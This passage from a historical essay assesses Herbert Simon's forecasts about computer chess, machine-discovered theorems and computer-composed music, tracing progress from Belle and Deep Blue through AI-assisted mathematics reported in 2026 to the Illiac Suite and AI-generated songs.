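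Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a machine with specialized chess hardware that searched about 160,000 positions a second. Belle won the 1980 world computer championship, although it was programmed with less chess knowledge than some of its rivals. In 1983 it became the first machine to earn a US master's rating, which starts at 2,200.

The next two leading machines, Hitech and Deep Thought, came from Simon's university, by then called Carnegie Mellon. Hitech combined special chips with a good deal of chess knowledge. Deep Thought was faster, and in November 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster who had several times been a candidate for the world title. Kasparov, the reigning champion, won both games of a match against it in October 1989. That December it beat Levy 4–0, 21 years after McCarthy had forecast that a machine would beat him within ten.

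In 1984, experts still disagreed about whether and when a computer would become chess champion. On a panel at a computing conference that year, Monty Newborn predicted it would happen in five years, and Tony Scherzer and Bob Hyatt said about the end of the century. Thompson called it inevitable but gave no date, and Tony Marsland said never, or not until people knew the limits of human skill. All of them worked on computer chess and had far more data than Simon had in 1957.

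### Deep Blue

IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team, who built Deep Blue. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Deep Blue reached roughly that speed, using 480 custom chips that together could examine about 200 million positions a second.

Kasparov lost the first game of his match against Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996, but he won three of the next five and drew the other two to win 4–2. In the rematch, in New York in May 1997, he won the first game and lost the second. After three draws, Deep Blue won the last game and the match, 3½–2½.

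These are rough figures for the main machines:

| Year | Machine | Positions a second | Rating |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 10 | 1,500 |
| 1983 | Belle | 160,000 | 2,200 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | 700,000 | 2,500 |
| Early 1990s | Deep Thought 2 | 3–5 million | 2,600 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 200 million | 2,850 |

American and international ratings differ slightly. Deep Blue played too few games to have a proper rating, so its figure is a guess based on Kasparov's. On these numbers, a 20-million-fold increase in speed came with a gain of about 1,350 points, or about 185 points for each tenfold increase.

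### Why it took forty years

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured this relationship more carefully, using the ratings and computing power of chess programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to the winners of 2019. They found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. The Deep Blue team had used a similar figure, 200 points, when they planned their hardware. Roughly steady gains in strength therefore require computing power to keep multiplying, as one would expect from the way the game tree grows.

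By the same numbers, the forecast was far out of reach. A human beginner rates about 800, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). If Bernstein's program started there, it needed another 1,850 points to match Petrosian by 1967. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, that would take about 44 million times as much. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power of chess programs grew by 38 per cent a year. Over ten years that is a factor of 25, or about 340 points, so better heuristics would have had to supply the other 1,500.

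On average, the programs gained 37.6 points a year. At that rate, a program rated 800 in 1957 would have reached 1,176 in 1967, close to Mac Hack's first rating. Progress in the decade of the forecast was therefore not unusually slow. At the same pace, a program would have gone from Mac Hack's 1,493 to Kasparov's level in about 36 years, or by 2003. Deep Blue reached that level a few years sooner because IBM paid for hundreds of special chips. Programs on ordinary PCs reached it in about 2005.

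In the same study's regression, variation in computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. This figure shows how closely strength followed computing power, but it is too high as an estimate of how much hardware contributed, because programmers improved their methods over the same decades in which computers got faster. A program from 2019 had both advantages over a program from 1970, so the 88 per cent includes much of the gain from better software.

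### Modern software on old machines

A more direct way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to keep the software fixed and slow the machine down. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a writer posting as hippke did this with Stockfish 8, released in 2016 and one of the strongest chess programs of its time. After having it play thousands of games against slower versions of itself, hippke estimated that it would have reached Kasparov's level on a good PC from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997. Better software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times more computing power.

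The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), moved the date to 1997 and noted that the PC programs people actually had did not reach that level until about 2006. However, its ratings and speeds seem to point to an earlier date. Stockfish 8 had to search roughly 83,000 positions a move to play at a rating of 2,850. At three minutes a move, that is about 460 positions a second, and a 1989 PC with a 386 processor could search 1,000. On either date, software was a large part of what ordinary computers lacked when Deep Blue won.

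Nobody has run Stockfish on a computer from 1967, but one can use hippke's ratings to estimate what it might do at various speeds:

| Positions a second | Positions in three minutes | Estimated rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| 25 | 4,500 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 18,000 | 2,450 |
| 250 | 45,000 | 2,750 |

The first row is an extrapolation, because its speed is below the slowest that hippke tested. Mac Hack ran at that speed, and the estimate is almost exactly its rating. If the estimate is even roughly right, Greenblatt got about as much out of 1,800 positions as programmers would fifty years later. Clever software has little to work with on very slow machines, as hippke also observed.

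A modern program might search more positions than Mac Hack did on the same computer. Mac Hack ran on a PDP-6, which executed instructions perhaps forty times more slowly than the 386. This suggests that a modern program on the PDP-6 would search 25 positions a second and have a rating of about 1,900, the level of a good club player. The fastest computer of 1967, the CDC 6600, was perhaps ten times faster than the PDP-6. At that speed, the program would search 250 positions a second and have a rating of about 2,750, enough to challenge Petrosian.

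This last estimate is very generous. The machines of 1967 had about a megabyte of memory at most, far less than Stockfish had in the tests, and Stockfish's baseline rating comes from games between computers. The 2020 post also implies that reaching Kasparov's level takes more than ten times as much speed as the later ratings suggest, which would put the CDC 6600 below 1,800. So it is uncertain whether any program could have made a 1967 computer play at champion level.

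In any case, nobody could have developed a program like Stockfish in 1967, because testing it would have taken too long. Stockfish's developers test each change over thousands of very fast games and keep the changes that help. On a 1967 machine that needed three minutes a move, a game of 80 plies would last four hours, and a thousand games would take more than five months. The later software depended partly on the later hardware, so fulfilling Simon's forecast would have required a much faster computer, either to play the games or to develop the program.

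### Did speed or knowledge beat Kasparov?

In its promotional literature, IBM attributed the 1997 victory mainly to hardware, a computer "finely tuned with customized processor chips", and mentioned expert knowledge only as an addition. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two essays with opposing views. In one, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan wrote that Deep Blue had won by "brute calculating ability". In the other, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued instead that chess knowledge explained most of Deep Blue's improvement since the first match.

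They start from Deep Blue's speed, which had only doubled in the year between the matches. They estimated that after pruning, the machine had an average of four or five continuations to examine from each position, so doubling its speed let it search less than half a ply deeper. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched noticed a change in the quality of its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position.

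Simon and Munakata thought the improvement came from three kinds of knowledge. Deep Blue had a large store of openings, it could score the positions at the end of its search, and, perhaps most important, it could recognise patterns and change the weights in its evaluation function to suit them. For example, a bishop might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked with the team, and Murray Campbell of IBM also said that the machine's chess knowledge had advanced a great deal that year.

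The match results fit this account but do not prove it. Deep Blue's score of 2 out of 6 in 1996 corresponds to a rating 120 points below Kasparov's, and its 3½ out of 6 in 1997 to one about 60 points above. Doubling the speed would account for some 60 to 75 points of this 180-point change, leaving more than half to be explained by knowledge. But six games are far too few to measure such differences. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost in 1997, he would have won the match. In Seirawan's view, Kasparov also contributed to his defeat by preparing poorly and not understanding the machine's weaknesses.

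Even if Simon and Munakata were right about 1997, they were explaining only the last step in a long process. Deep Blue could benefit from finer chess knowledge that year because it was already good enough to win a game against the champion, mostly because of its speed. Hsu and his colleagues had concluded from Deep Thought 2 that they needed to fill gaps in its chess knowledge, and that a machine should search more selectively as it searches deeper. These were improvements to a machine that already examined millions of positions a second.

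Selective search also meant something different by the time of Deep Blue. Bernstein's program and Mac Hack discarded most moves before examining them. Deep Blue examined nearly all moves to a considerable depth and then followed some lines much further. If it extended the wrong lines, the full search still protected it from simple mistakes.

Deep Blue's search counts against the 1957 premise that a program could play at the top level while examining as few positions as a human master does. Simon and Munakata put the human limit at about 1,000 branches per move and Deep Blue's total at 18 billion in three minutes. They acknowledged that its basic strategy was "not meant to imitate a human". Chess knowledge helped, but the program still needed an enormous search.

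Later programs relied on search somewhat less. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, used a neural network to judge positions and examined far fewer of them than Stockfish did, though still tens of thousands a second. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, an approach that looks more like Samuel's checkers program than the NSS program. Simon was right that good judgement can replace a lot of search, but wrong to expect that people could write that judgement down as rules within ten years.

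### "The world's chess champion"

Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, but the match was an exhibition, so he kept his title until Vladimir Kramnik beat him in 2000. Kasparov was also not the only champion in 1997, since he had broken with the international chess federation, which recognised Anatoly Karpov instead. No computer has ever held the title, so the forecast, taken literally, remains unfulfilled.

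But it would be silly to insist on this, since Simon was talking about how well a computer would play. A six-game exhibition is weak evidence that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov, but later results settled that the best computers are stronger than the best people. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then the champion, 4–2. By 2021 the best version of Stockfish had a rating of 3,547, which is 665 points above the highest any person has reached. A player with that record human rating could expect to score about two points in a hundred games against it.

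Simon's clause about the rules does not explain why his prediction had failed by 1967. Chess authorities were willing to let a computer play that year. According to the anthropology blog CASTAC, the Massachusetts federation required only that Mac Hack become a member before it entered the tournament. Mac Hack was losing to amateurs, so it could not have qualified for a world championship match under any rules. The clause matters only from about 1997, when computers were strong enough to win the title but the championship was still only open to people. On the most sensible reading of Simon's words, his chess forecast came true thirty years late.

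## Machine-discovered theorems from 1958 to 2026

Simon's forecast about mathematics came true in May 2026, 29 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov and more than 58 years after the deadline. Earlier programs met some of the forecast's four requirements (discovery, proof, novelty and importance), but none clearly met them all.

"Discover" is the hardest word in the prediction to interpret. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, but people don't say he discovered it, because Fermat had stated it more than 350 years earlier. But someone who disproves a famous conjecture has discovered something, even though another person posed the question.

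### Theorem provers before the deadline

By 1959 Herbert Gelernter and his colleagues at IBM had a program that proved theorems in school geometry. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backward from the goal, but it also used a diagram, which people typed in as coordinates. Before trying to prove that two lines were equal, for example, it measured them in the diagram and dropped the subproblem if the lengths differed. This heuristic was very effective, but people supplied every theorem and its figure, and the theorems came from textbooks and examinations.

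In 1960 Gelernter made a three-year forecast about number theory. The closest result came in 1962, when D. H. Lehmer, Emma Lehmer, W. H. Mills and John Selfridge published a machine proof about cubic residues, the remainders that cubes leave when divided by a prime. They showed that every prime, with a few small exceptions, has three cubic residues in a row, none of them above 23,534. The theorem was new, and the computer worked through a large tree of cases to prove it. But the mathematicians had chosen the theorem and worked out how to divide it into cases, and their program could do nothing else. Gelernter was presumably thinking of machines that would find proofs for themselves.

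The best candidate for a machine-discovered theorem within Simon's ten years is a 1966 result in lattice theory. A lattice is a collection in which any two elements have a smallest element above both and a largest element below both, as any two whole numbers have a least common multiple and a greatest common divisor. A team in Princeton had built a series of programs called SAM, for "semi-automated mathematics", that let a person at a terminal guide the search for a proof. In one session, the user noticed that a formula the program had derived led directly to the answer to a question the mathematician Robert Bumcrot had left open the year before.

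The formula became known as SAM's lemma. It was new, and the machine had derived it without being asked to, which brought it closer to discovery than most later programs came. But a person had to recognise its use, and it settled only a small question in a specialised area. Researchers later used it mainly as a test problem for other theorem provers.

### AM and the four-colour theorem

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, searched for interesting mathematical ideas but did not prove theorems. Lenat gave it about 115 concepts, such as sets and equality, and some 250 heuristics for creating new concepts and choosing which to explore further. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of a divisor, this heuristic led it to numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. It then found that every number it tried was a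 product of primes in only one way, and that the even numbers it tried were sums of two primes.

Both observations were centuries old. The second is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742. AM also explored numbers with unusually many divisors. These were new to Lenat, but the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

It is also hard to say how much of this AM did alone. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna pointed out that the program did not seem to match Lenat's description of it. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation of AM's success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to one of them often gave another meaningful concept. As the concepts became more complicated, such changes produced mostly nonsense. Lenat's choice of Lisp had therefore supplied more of the mathematics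 than he realised.

The four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved at the University of Illinois in 1976, was far more important than anything AM found. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852.

Appel and Haken imagined the smallest map that needs five colours and showed that no such map can exist:

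1. They found a set of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries such that the imagined map would have to contain at least one of them.
2. For each arrangement, a computer checked that one could shrink it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then extend the colouring to the original.
3. The imagined map would therefore need only four colours after all, which is a contradiction.

The checking took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and no person could have done it all by hand. This worried many mathematicians, who were used to reading proofs. But people supplied the conjecture, the strategy and most of the set of arrangements, so the computer did not discover the theorem or come up with the idea of the proof.

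### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

In October 1996 William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, settled a question that had been open since the 1930s. It concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". Herbert Robbins asked whether three laws were enough to derive all the others:

x + y = y + x
(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
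n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

The third law holds in ordinary logic. "Neither x nor y" and "y but not x" together cover every case in which x is false, so negating them gives x. Robbins asked whether, conversely, any system that obeys these three laws must also obey the rest of Boolean algebra, including simple laws such as n(n(x)) = x. Neither he nor Edward Huntington could prove it, nor could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

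EQP derived new equations from old ones by replacing equals with equals. For example, from x + 0 = x and (y + z) − z = y, it could derive y − 0 = y by setting z to 0 and replacing y + 0 with y. The program repeated this step on a growing collection of equations and used the simpler ones to shorten the others. It also treated all orders and bracketings of a sum as the same expression. Otherwise it might have stored a sum of five terms in 1,680 ways.

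McCune set a limit on the length of equations and had the program favour short ones. These are heuristics, because a proof may need a long equation that the program has discarded. The successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory, and it produced a proof short enough for people to check.

Steve Winker had also made the problem easier by showing that it was enough to find two elements c and d for which n(c + d) = n(c), and EQP proved that such elements exist. EQP still found the difficult part of the proof by itself, which makes the Robbins conjecture the first well-known open problem that a general theorem prover solved. The result passes the tests of proof and novelty. But Robbins had stated the theorem 60 years earlier, most people who had worked on it expected it to be true, and it had little effect on the rest of mathematics.

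### Neural networks and the first Erdős problems

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a neural network that learned by playing matrix multiplication as a game, found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49. This was the first improvement since 1969, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Nobody had told the program that 47 was possible, and anyone can prove that the method works by multiplying it out. If this theorem counts as important, the forecast came true in 2022. But it covers only one size of matrix in one unusual kind of arithmetic, so most mathematicians would probably call it a neat improvement rather than an important theorem.

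Language models came to research mathematics later, and some of their early successes were smaller than they sounded. A timeline from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, lists Erdős problem 707 as resolved in October 2025 with a "vibe-coded" proof. (The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems.) But Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon had found a counterexample themselves, and ChatGPT only wrote the Lean version of the proof. They also learned that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

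In January 2026 two AI systems, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, solved Erdős problem 728 with little human help. The theorem was new but minor. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's test of one of its models on ten research problems the next month. The experts who set the problems already had solutions, so even a perfect score would not have produced a new theorem.

### The unit-distance conjecture

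On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős. The conjecture concerns a problem he posed in 1946, which is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart.

Placing n points 1 apart in a line gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid gives about 2n. Reducing the grid's spacing gives more. If the spacing is 1/5, a step of 3/5 across and 4/5 up has length 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside the grid then has 12 others at distance 1 instead of four. Erdős chose the spacing carefully and obtained n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

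The model proved that some arrangements do, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Because δ stays the same as n grows, the new arrangements beat the grid by a factor that grows without limit.

The proof extends the trick with the grid. A point in the plane corresponds to a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. If a and b are restricted to whole numbers, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is the step of length 1. Primes that split in this way therefore give unit steps, and more splitting gives more of them.

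The model's proof uses larger number systems, called number fields, in which one ordinary prime can split into many pairs of factors. One factor is chosen from each pair, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pairs. Normally another quantity, the class number, could grow fast enough to cancel this gain. The proof uses an infinite tower of fields in which the class number grows too slowly to do so. Number theorists had known since the 1960s that such towers exist.

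Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a simpler version. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace most of its ingredients to earlier work in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The new step was to let the size of the number field grow without limit. They also found part of the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle", since a single prime, such as 101, can replace the several that the model used. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that a team working on automatic translation into Lean then produced a computer-checked version of 14,831 lines. That version assumes two earlier theorems about number fields without proving them.

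People contributed less to this result than to any of the earlier ones. OpenAI's staff gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems, and it produced the mathematics "in one shot". Nobody had reduced the problem to an easier one, as Winker had for EQP, or told the model to try number theory. People later worked with another AI system to improve the explanation.

It seems fair to say the model discovered this theorem. Erdős had asked the question but given the wrong answer, and most experts probably agreed with him. The result was new, and its importance is hard to dispute. Noga Alon, a leading expert, believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously "that I find exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous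 math problem* (2026). Thomas Bloom was more reserved, answering with a "moderated yes" when asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better.

### How the methods differ from those of 1957

The Logic Theorist could take only steps that its rules allowed, and Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the heuristics for choosing among them. EQP was much faster and had better rules, but it worked in broadly the same way. A language model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text and then from practice on problems. It has no fixed list of steps, and it writes out its reasoning in words and formulas, much as a mathematician does.

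This lets the model bring in ideas from distant fields. The Logic Theorist could not have applied number theory to a geometry problem, because it could not express either subject. The model's working notes on the unit-distance problem include the line "number fields deserve a closer look". This is a heuristic in the sense Simon took from Pólya, but no programmer had written it down.

A language model's freedom in writing proofs also lets it write false steps that look convincing, so its proofs need checking, whereas every step the Logic Theorist took was valid. Simon had expected an algorithm to do such checking, and Lean can do it once a person or another program has translated the proof into Lean's language.

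### Theorems that nobody had stated

Results from later in 2026 meet a stricter standard, under which a computer has to come up with the statement of a theorem as well as its proof. The unit-distance theorem arguably falls short of this standard because its statement is only the opposite of what Erdős had written.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August, and on 6 October the company released results on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000, and the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of the 372 were complete solutions and 42 per cent came with a full proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within four days and repaired 14 others. The results took about three hours of computing on average and cost perhaps $100 to $1,000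 each. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

One result concerned how fast two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied. The school method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a method in the late 1960s that takes about n^2.81, and mathematicians had been lowering the exponent ever since. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many experts were confident that 2 was the true value. The October release contained a machine-discovered proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, and on 24 November OpenAI released one that it is exactly 9/4. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem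 in his field.

The results are similar for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since 1965 programs have computed it for N samples in about N log N operations, and nobody knew whether fewer would be enough. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's October method lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999, and adds that he did not expect anyone to use it soon. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists both this method and one from the same release for multiplying whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps.

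In November a much stronger result replaced the first one. The model proved that the minimum is about N times the square root of log N for circuits in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that earlier proofs of a lower limit had all needed extra restrictions, such as a ban on multiplying by numbers larger than one. Maier calculates that the saving on a million samples is at most four- or fivefold, because the logarithm of a million is roughly 20 and the square root of 20 is roughly 4.5. The theorem also doesn't count work such as moving data in memory. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, and a blogger rebuilt and rechecked it within a day. When he changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the checker correctly rejected it.

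Simon's wording does not require the computer to choose its own question, and mathematicians often make discoveries while working on questions that other people posed. An even stricter test could add that requirement. Wang's theorem-printing program and AM were attempts at this, but neither found anything important, and in 2026 people were still choosing the problems.

### Conjectures that people had stated

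Many of the most celebrated results of 2026 are proofs of statements that people had already written down. For example, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that a certain kind of polynomial always has at least one variable with a large influence on its value. They also showed why this mattered, by proving that if it was true, quantum computers could have no enormous advantage on most inputs to a large class of yes-or-no problems. An AI proved the conjecture in November 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

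The same is true of the Millennium problems, a list from 2000 with a $1 million prize for each. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September, with the results fully written in Lean.

The most famous result was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, released on 20 November by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex values of s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from a known series of exceptions, the function equals zero only when the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

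Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude. He started from two ideas that he had found worked together in a simpler setting, and steered towards a way of combining them for the real problem. Claude then did much of the rest, including work in areas where Alpöge is not an expert. He released the proof before he fully understood it. The proof is therefore a joint achievement, less purely the machine's work than the unit-distance proof.

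The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to read. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after confirming four things:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The code compiled without errors on dozens of people's machines.
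- The theorem at the end of the proof was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several independent checking programs accepted every step.

Two of those programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*) and Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran separate checks with the same result. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted.

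This theorem is more important than the one about unit distances. But Riemann had stated it 167 years earlier, and it had long been assumed true, so the proof is a weaker example of a machine discovering a theorem. Mathematicians were more surprised by the timing than by the result. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

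## The music and psychology forecasts

The music and psychology forecasts are harder to judge than the chess and theorem forecasts, which a match result or a checked proof can settle. Judging the music forecast depends on critics' taste, and judging the psychology forecast depends on what counts as a statement about programs. A computer had already written a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, when Simon predicted that one would write music of "considerable aesthetic value". A competent judge had recommended ILLIAC music to him, almost certainly this piece.

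### How Hiller and Isaacson made the Illiac Suite

Lejaren Hiller, a chemist at the University of Illinois, had studied composition at Princeton. He had written a program that traced random paths for rubber molecules, and one day in the laboratory he realized he could replace the geometry of carbon bonds with the rules of counterpoint, the art of combining melodies. In a 1983 interview reprinted in Bewley's *Lejaren A. Hiller* (2004), he recalled that he and another chemist, Leonard Isaacson, wrote the piece "completely as a bootleg job at night".

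The program generated random whole numbers, about a thousand a second, and each number stood for a note. It tested each note against the rules and kept the first one that passed. If no note could pass, it erased part of the piece and tried again.

Suppose a melody's last note was C, and the program drew the B nearly an octave above it. The rules forbade leaps of a seventh, so the program rejected the B and drew again. Other rules applied to the instruments together. If the cello had a C and the viola the G above it, they could not both move up a step to D and A, because that would make two fifths in a row.

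Each of the four movements records an experiment. The first contains short melodies, then settings in two and four parts. The second starts with random notes and adds the rules of strict counterpoint in stages until nearly all of them apply. The third deals with rhythm, loudness and ways of playing, such as plucking the strings.

For the fourth movement, Hiller and Isaacson replaced the rules with a Markov chain, in which the probability of each choice depends on the choices just before it. After a small step upwards, for example, a program might have a 60 per cent chance of another small step and a 2 per cent chance of an octave leap. They calculated the probabilities partly from the sizes of the intervals and partly from the overtone series, the higher pitches that sound faintly within a musical note.

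People contributed little once the program was running. Hiller and Isaacson write in *Illiac Suite for String Quartet* that their only arranging was to choose the form of each movement, set the tempos, and move the cello part down an octave and the violin parts up. They took the music from a much larger body of output by unbiased sampling, so that the suite would be typical of the program's work rather than a selection of its best. This makes it a fairer test than most later computer music. But they called the piece "a laboratory notebook" and said their main aim was not to present a work of art.

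The method could reject a wrong note but could not tell a good piece from a dull one. In *Experimental Music*, Hiller and Isaacson (1959) acknowledged that composers are usually thought to rely on their ear as well as on technical rules, and that someone would have to express the ear's judgements as rules before a computer could use them. Chess programmers had the same difficulty expressing a master's judgement as rules.

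### How musicians received it

A quartet played the first three movements at the university on 9 August 1956, and newspapers nationwide carried the story. Hiller appeared in *Time* and *Newsweek*, and his biographer James Bohn says he "was very famous for 15 minutes" (quoted in Gage 2021, *He Touched a Nerve*).

Musicians were mostly hostile, by Hiller's own account. They saw him as an ex-chemist who had bungled into composing, and he spent years fighting that reputation. The composer Milton Babbitt, who had taught him at Princeton, was an exception. But Babbitt was a friend, and when he praised the idea of composing by computer, most of the suite did not yet exist.

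Hiller was recalling this 27 years later and had a grievance, but another composer who worked with computers gives a similar picture. Ames (1987), in *Automated Composition in Retrospect*, describes "continuing-and often virulent-resistance" to such music and complains that many critics judged it by standards irrelevant to its composers' aims. Simon had made critics the judges, so if they were still resisting in 1987, that counts against his forecast even if Ames is right about their standards.

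When Hiller died in 1994, *The New York Times* called the suite the first substantial piece of music composed on a computer, which is praise for being first rather than for aesthetic value.

### Computer music by 1967

Shortly before the suite, in July 1956, Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho of the Burroughs company broadcast "Push Button Bertha", a popular tune that their DATATRON computer had composed by much the same method of choosing notes at random and testing them.

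Many more pieces followed. Hiller and Robert Baker's *Computer Cantata* (1962) mainly demonstrated their programming system, and they admitted that some of its procedures had more aesthetic value than others. Pierre Barbaud presented computer-composed pieces in Paris as early as 1960. For *Sonoriferous Loops* (1964), Herbert Brün's program chose the pitches and rhythms, using a set probability that each instrument would rest (26 per cent for the flute in the opening bars). Brün then added tempos and loudness by hand. By 1970 researchers had completed a "startling number" of experiments, according to *Two Pioneering Projects from the Early History of Computer-Aided Algorithmic Composition* (2012).

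The work of Iannis Xenakis, a Greek composer in Paris, is the best candidate for fulfilling the forecast on time. His 1962 program took as input the length of the piece, the average length of a section, the instruments, and the range of densities in notes per second. It then drew a density for each section at random and filled the section with notes. For *Morsima-Amorsima*, a 17-minute piece for violin, cello, double bass and piano, Xenakis set the range at 0.07 to 28 notes per second.

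Simon had said that a computer would write the music, and on the natural reading of those words nothing from before November 1967 qualifies. One could argue that critics had accepted computer music by then, since Xenakis was a serious composer with a growing reputation. But he modelled his program on *Achorripsis*, which he had composed in 1957 by similar statistical methods without a computer. A critic who admired the later pieces would reasonably have given Xenakis the credit, because the computer only carried out a person's idea, as it did with the four-colour theorem.

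Critics also had doubts about the related field of electronic music, in which composers use machines to produce the sounds but usually choose the notes themselves. In September 1964 Harold Schonberg of *The New York Times* complained of boredom and blamed it partly on composers who "simply had little talent" (*Historical Materials from the Exhibit* reprints the passage). His complaint was about people, so it is weak evidence of how he would have judged a good piece by a machine.

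### Imitation Bach and songs on request

In the 1980s David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, developed a program that composed music without his having to write down the rules of good music. The program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, took short fragments from scores by a single composer, such as Bach, so Cope did not have to explain what makes a phrase sound like Bach. It then worked out which fragments could follow which and recombined them into a new piece.

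The best-known test took place at the University of Oregon in 1997. An audience heard three pieces, one by Bach, one by Cope's program and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. That November, George Johnson reported in *The New York Times* that the listeners took the program's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the computer's. The result dismayed the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had written in 1979 that a program would have to live in the world and feel something before it could compose such music.

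The result was striking, but it came from one evening and one piece by each composer. The listeners, who were not critics, judged whether a piece sounded like Bach, and a skilful forgery can pass that test without having much merit as new music.

Services such as Suno now use neural networks to turn a written request into a finished song, including the singing. In November 2025 the streaming company Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos published a survey in which 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks, and 97 per cent failed to tell which were AI-generated. If passing meant labelling all three tracks correctly, someone who guessed would fail seven times out of eight, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds, though the listeners still did no better than guessing.

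The same month, a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped *Billboard*'s chart of country downloads. A song can top that chart with only a few thousand sales, and the forecast was about acceptance by critics, not buyers.

It is often hard to tell how much of such a song is the machine's work. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, wrote the words for Xania Monet, a singer whose voice and music she generated with Suno. Someone who writes only the request can still generate many versions and keep the best. If one song in a hundred is good, a user who makes 200 has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one good song, and the public hears only that one. Hiller and Isaacson's unbiased sampling would also have included the 99 in every hundred that were not good.

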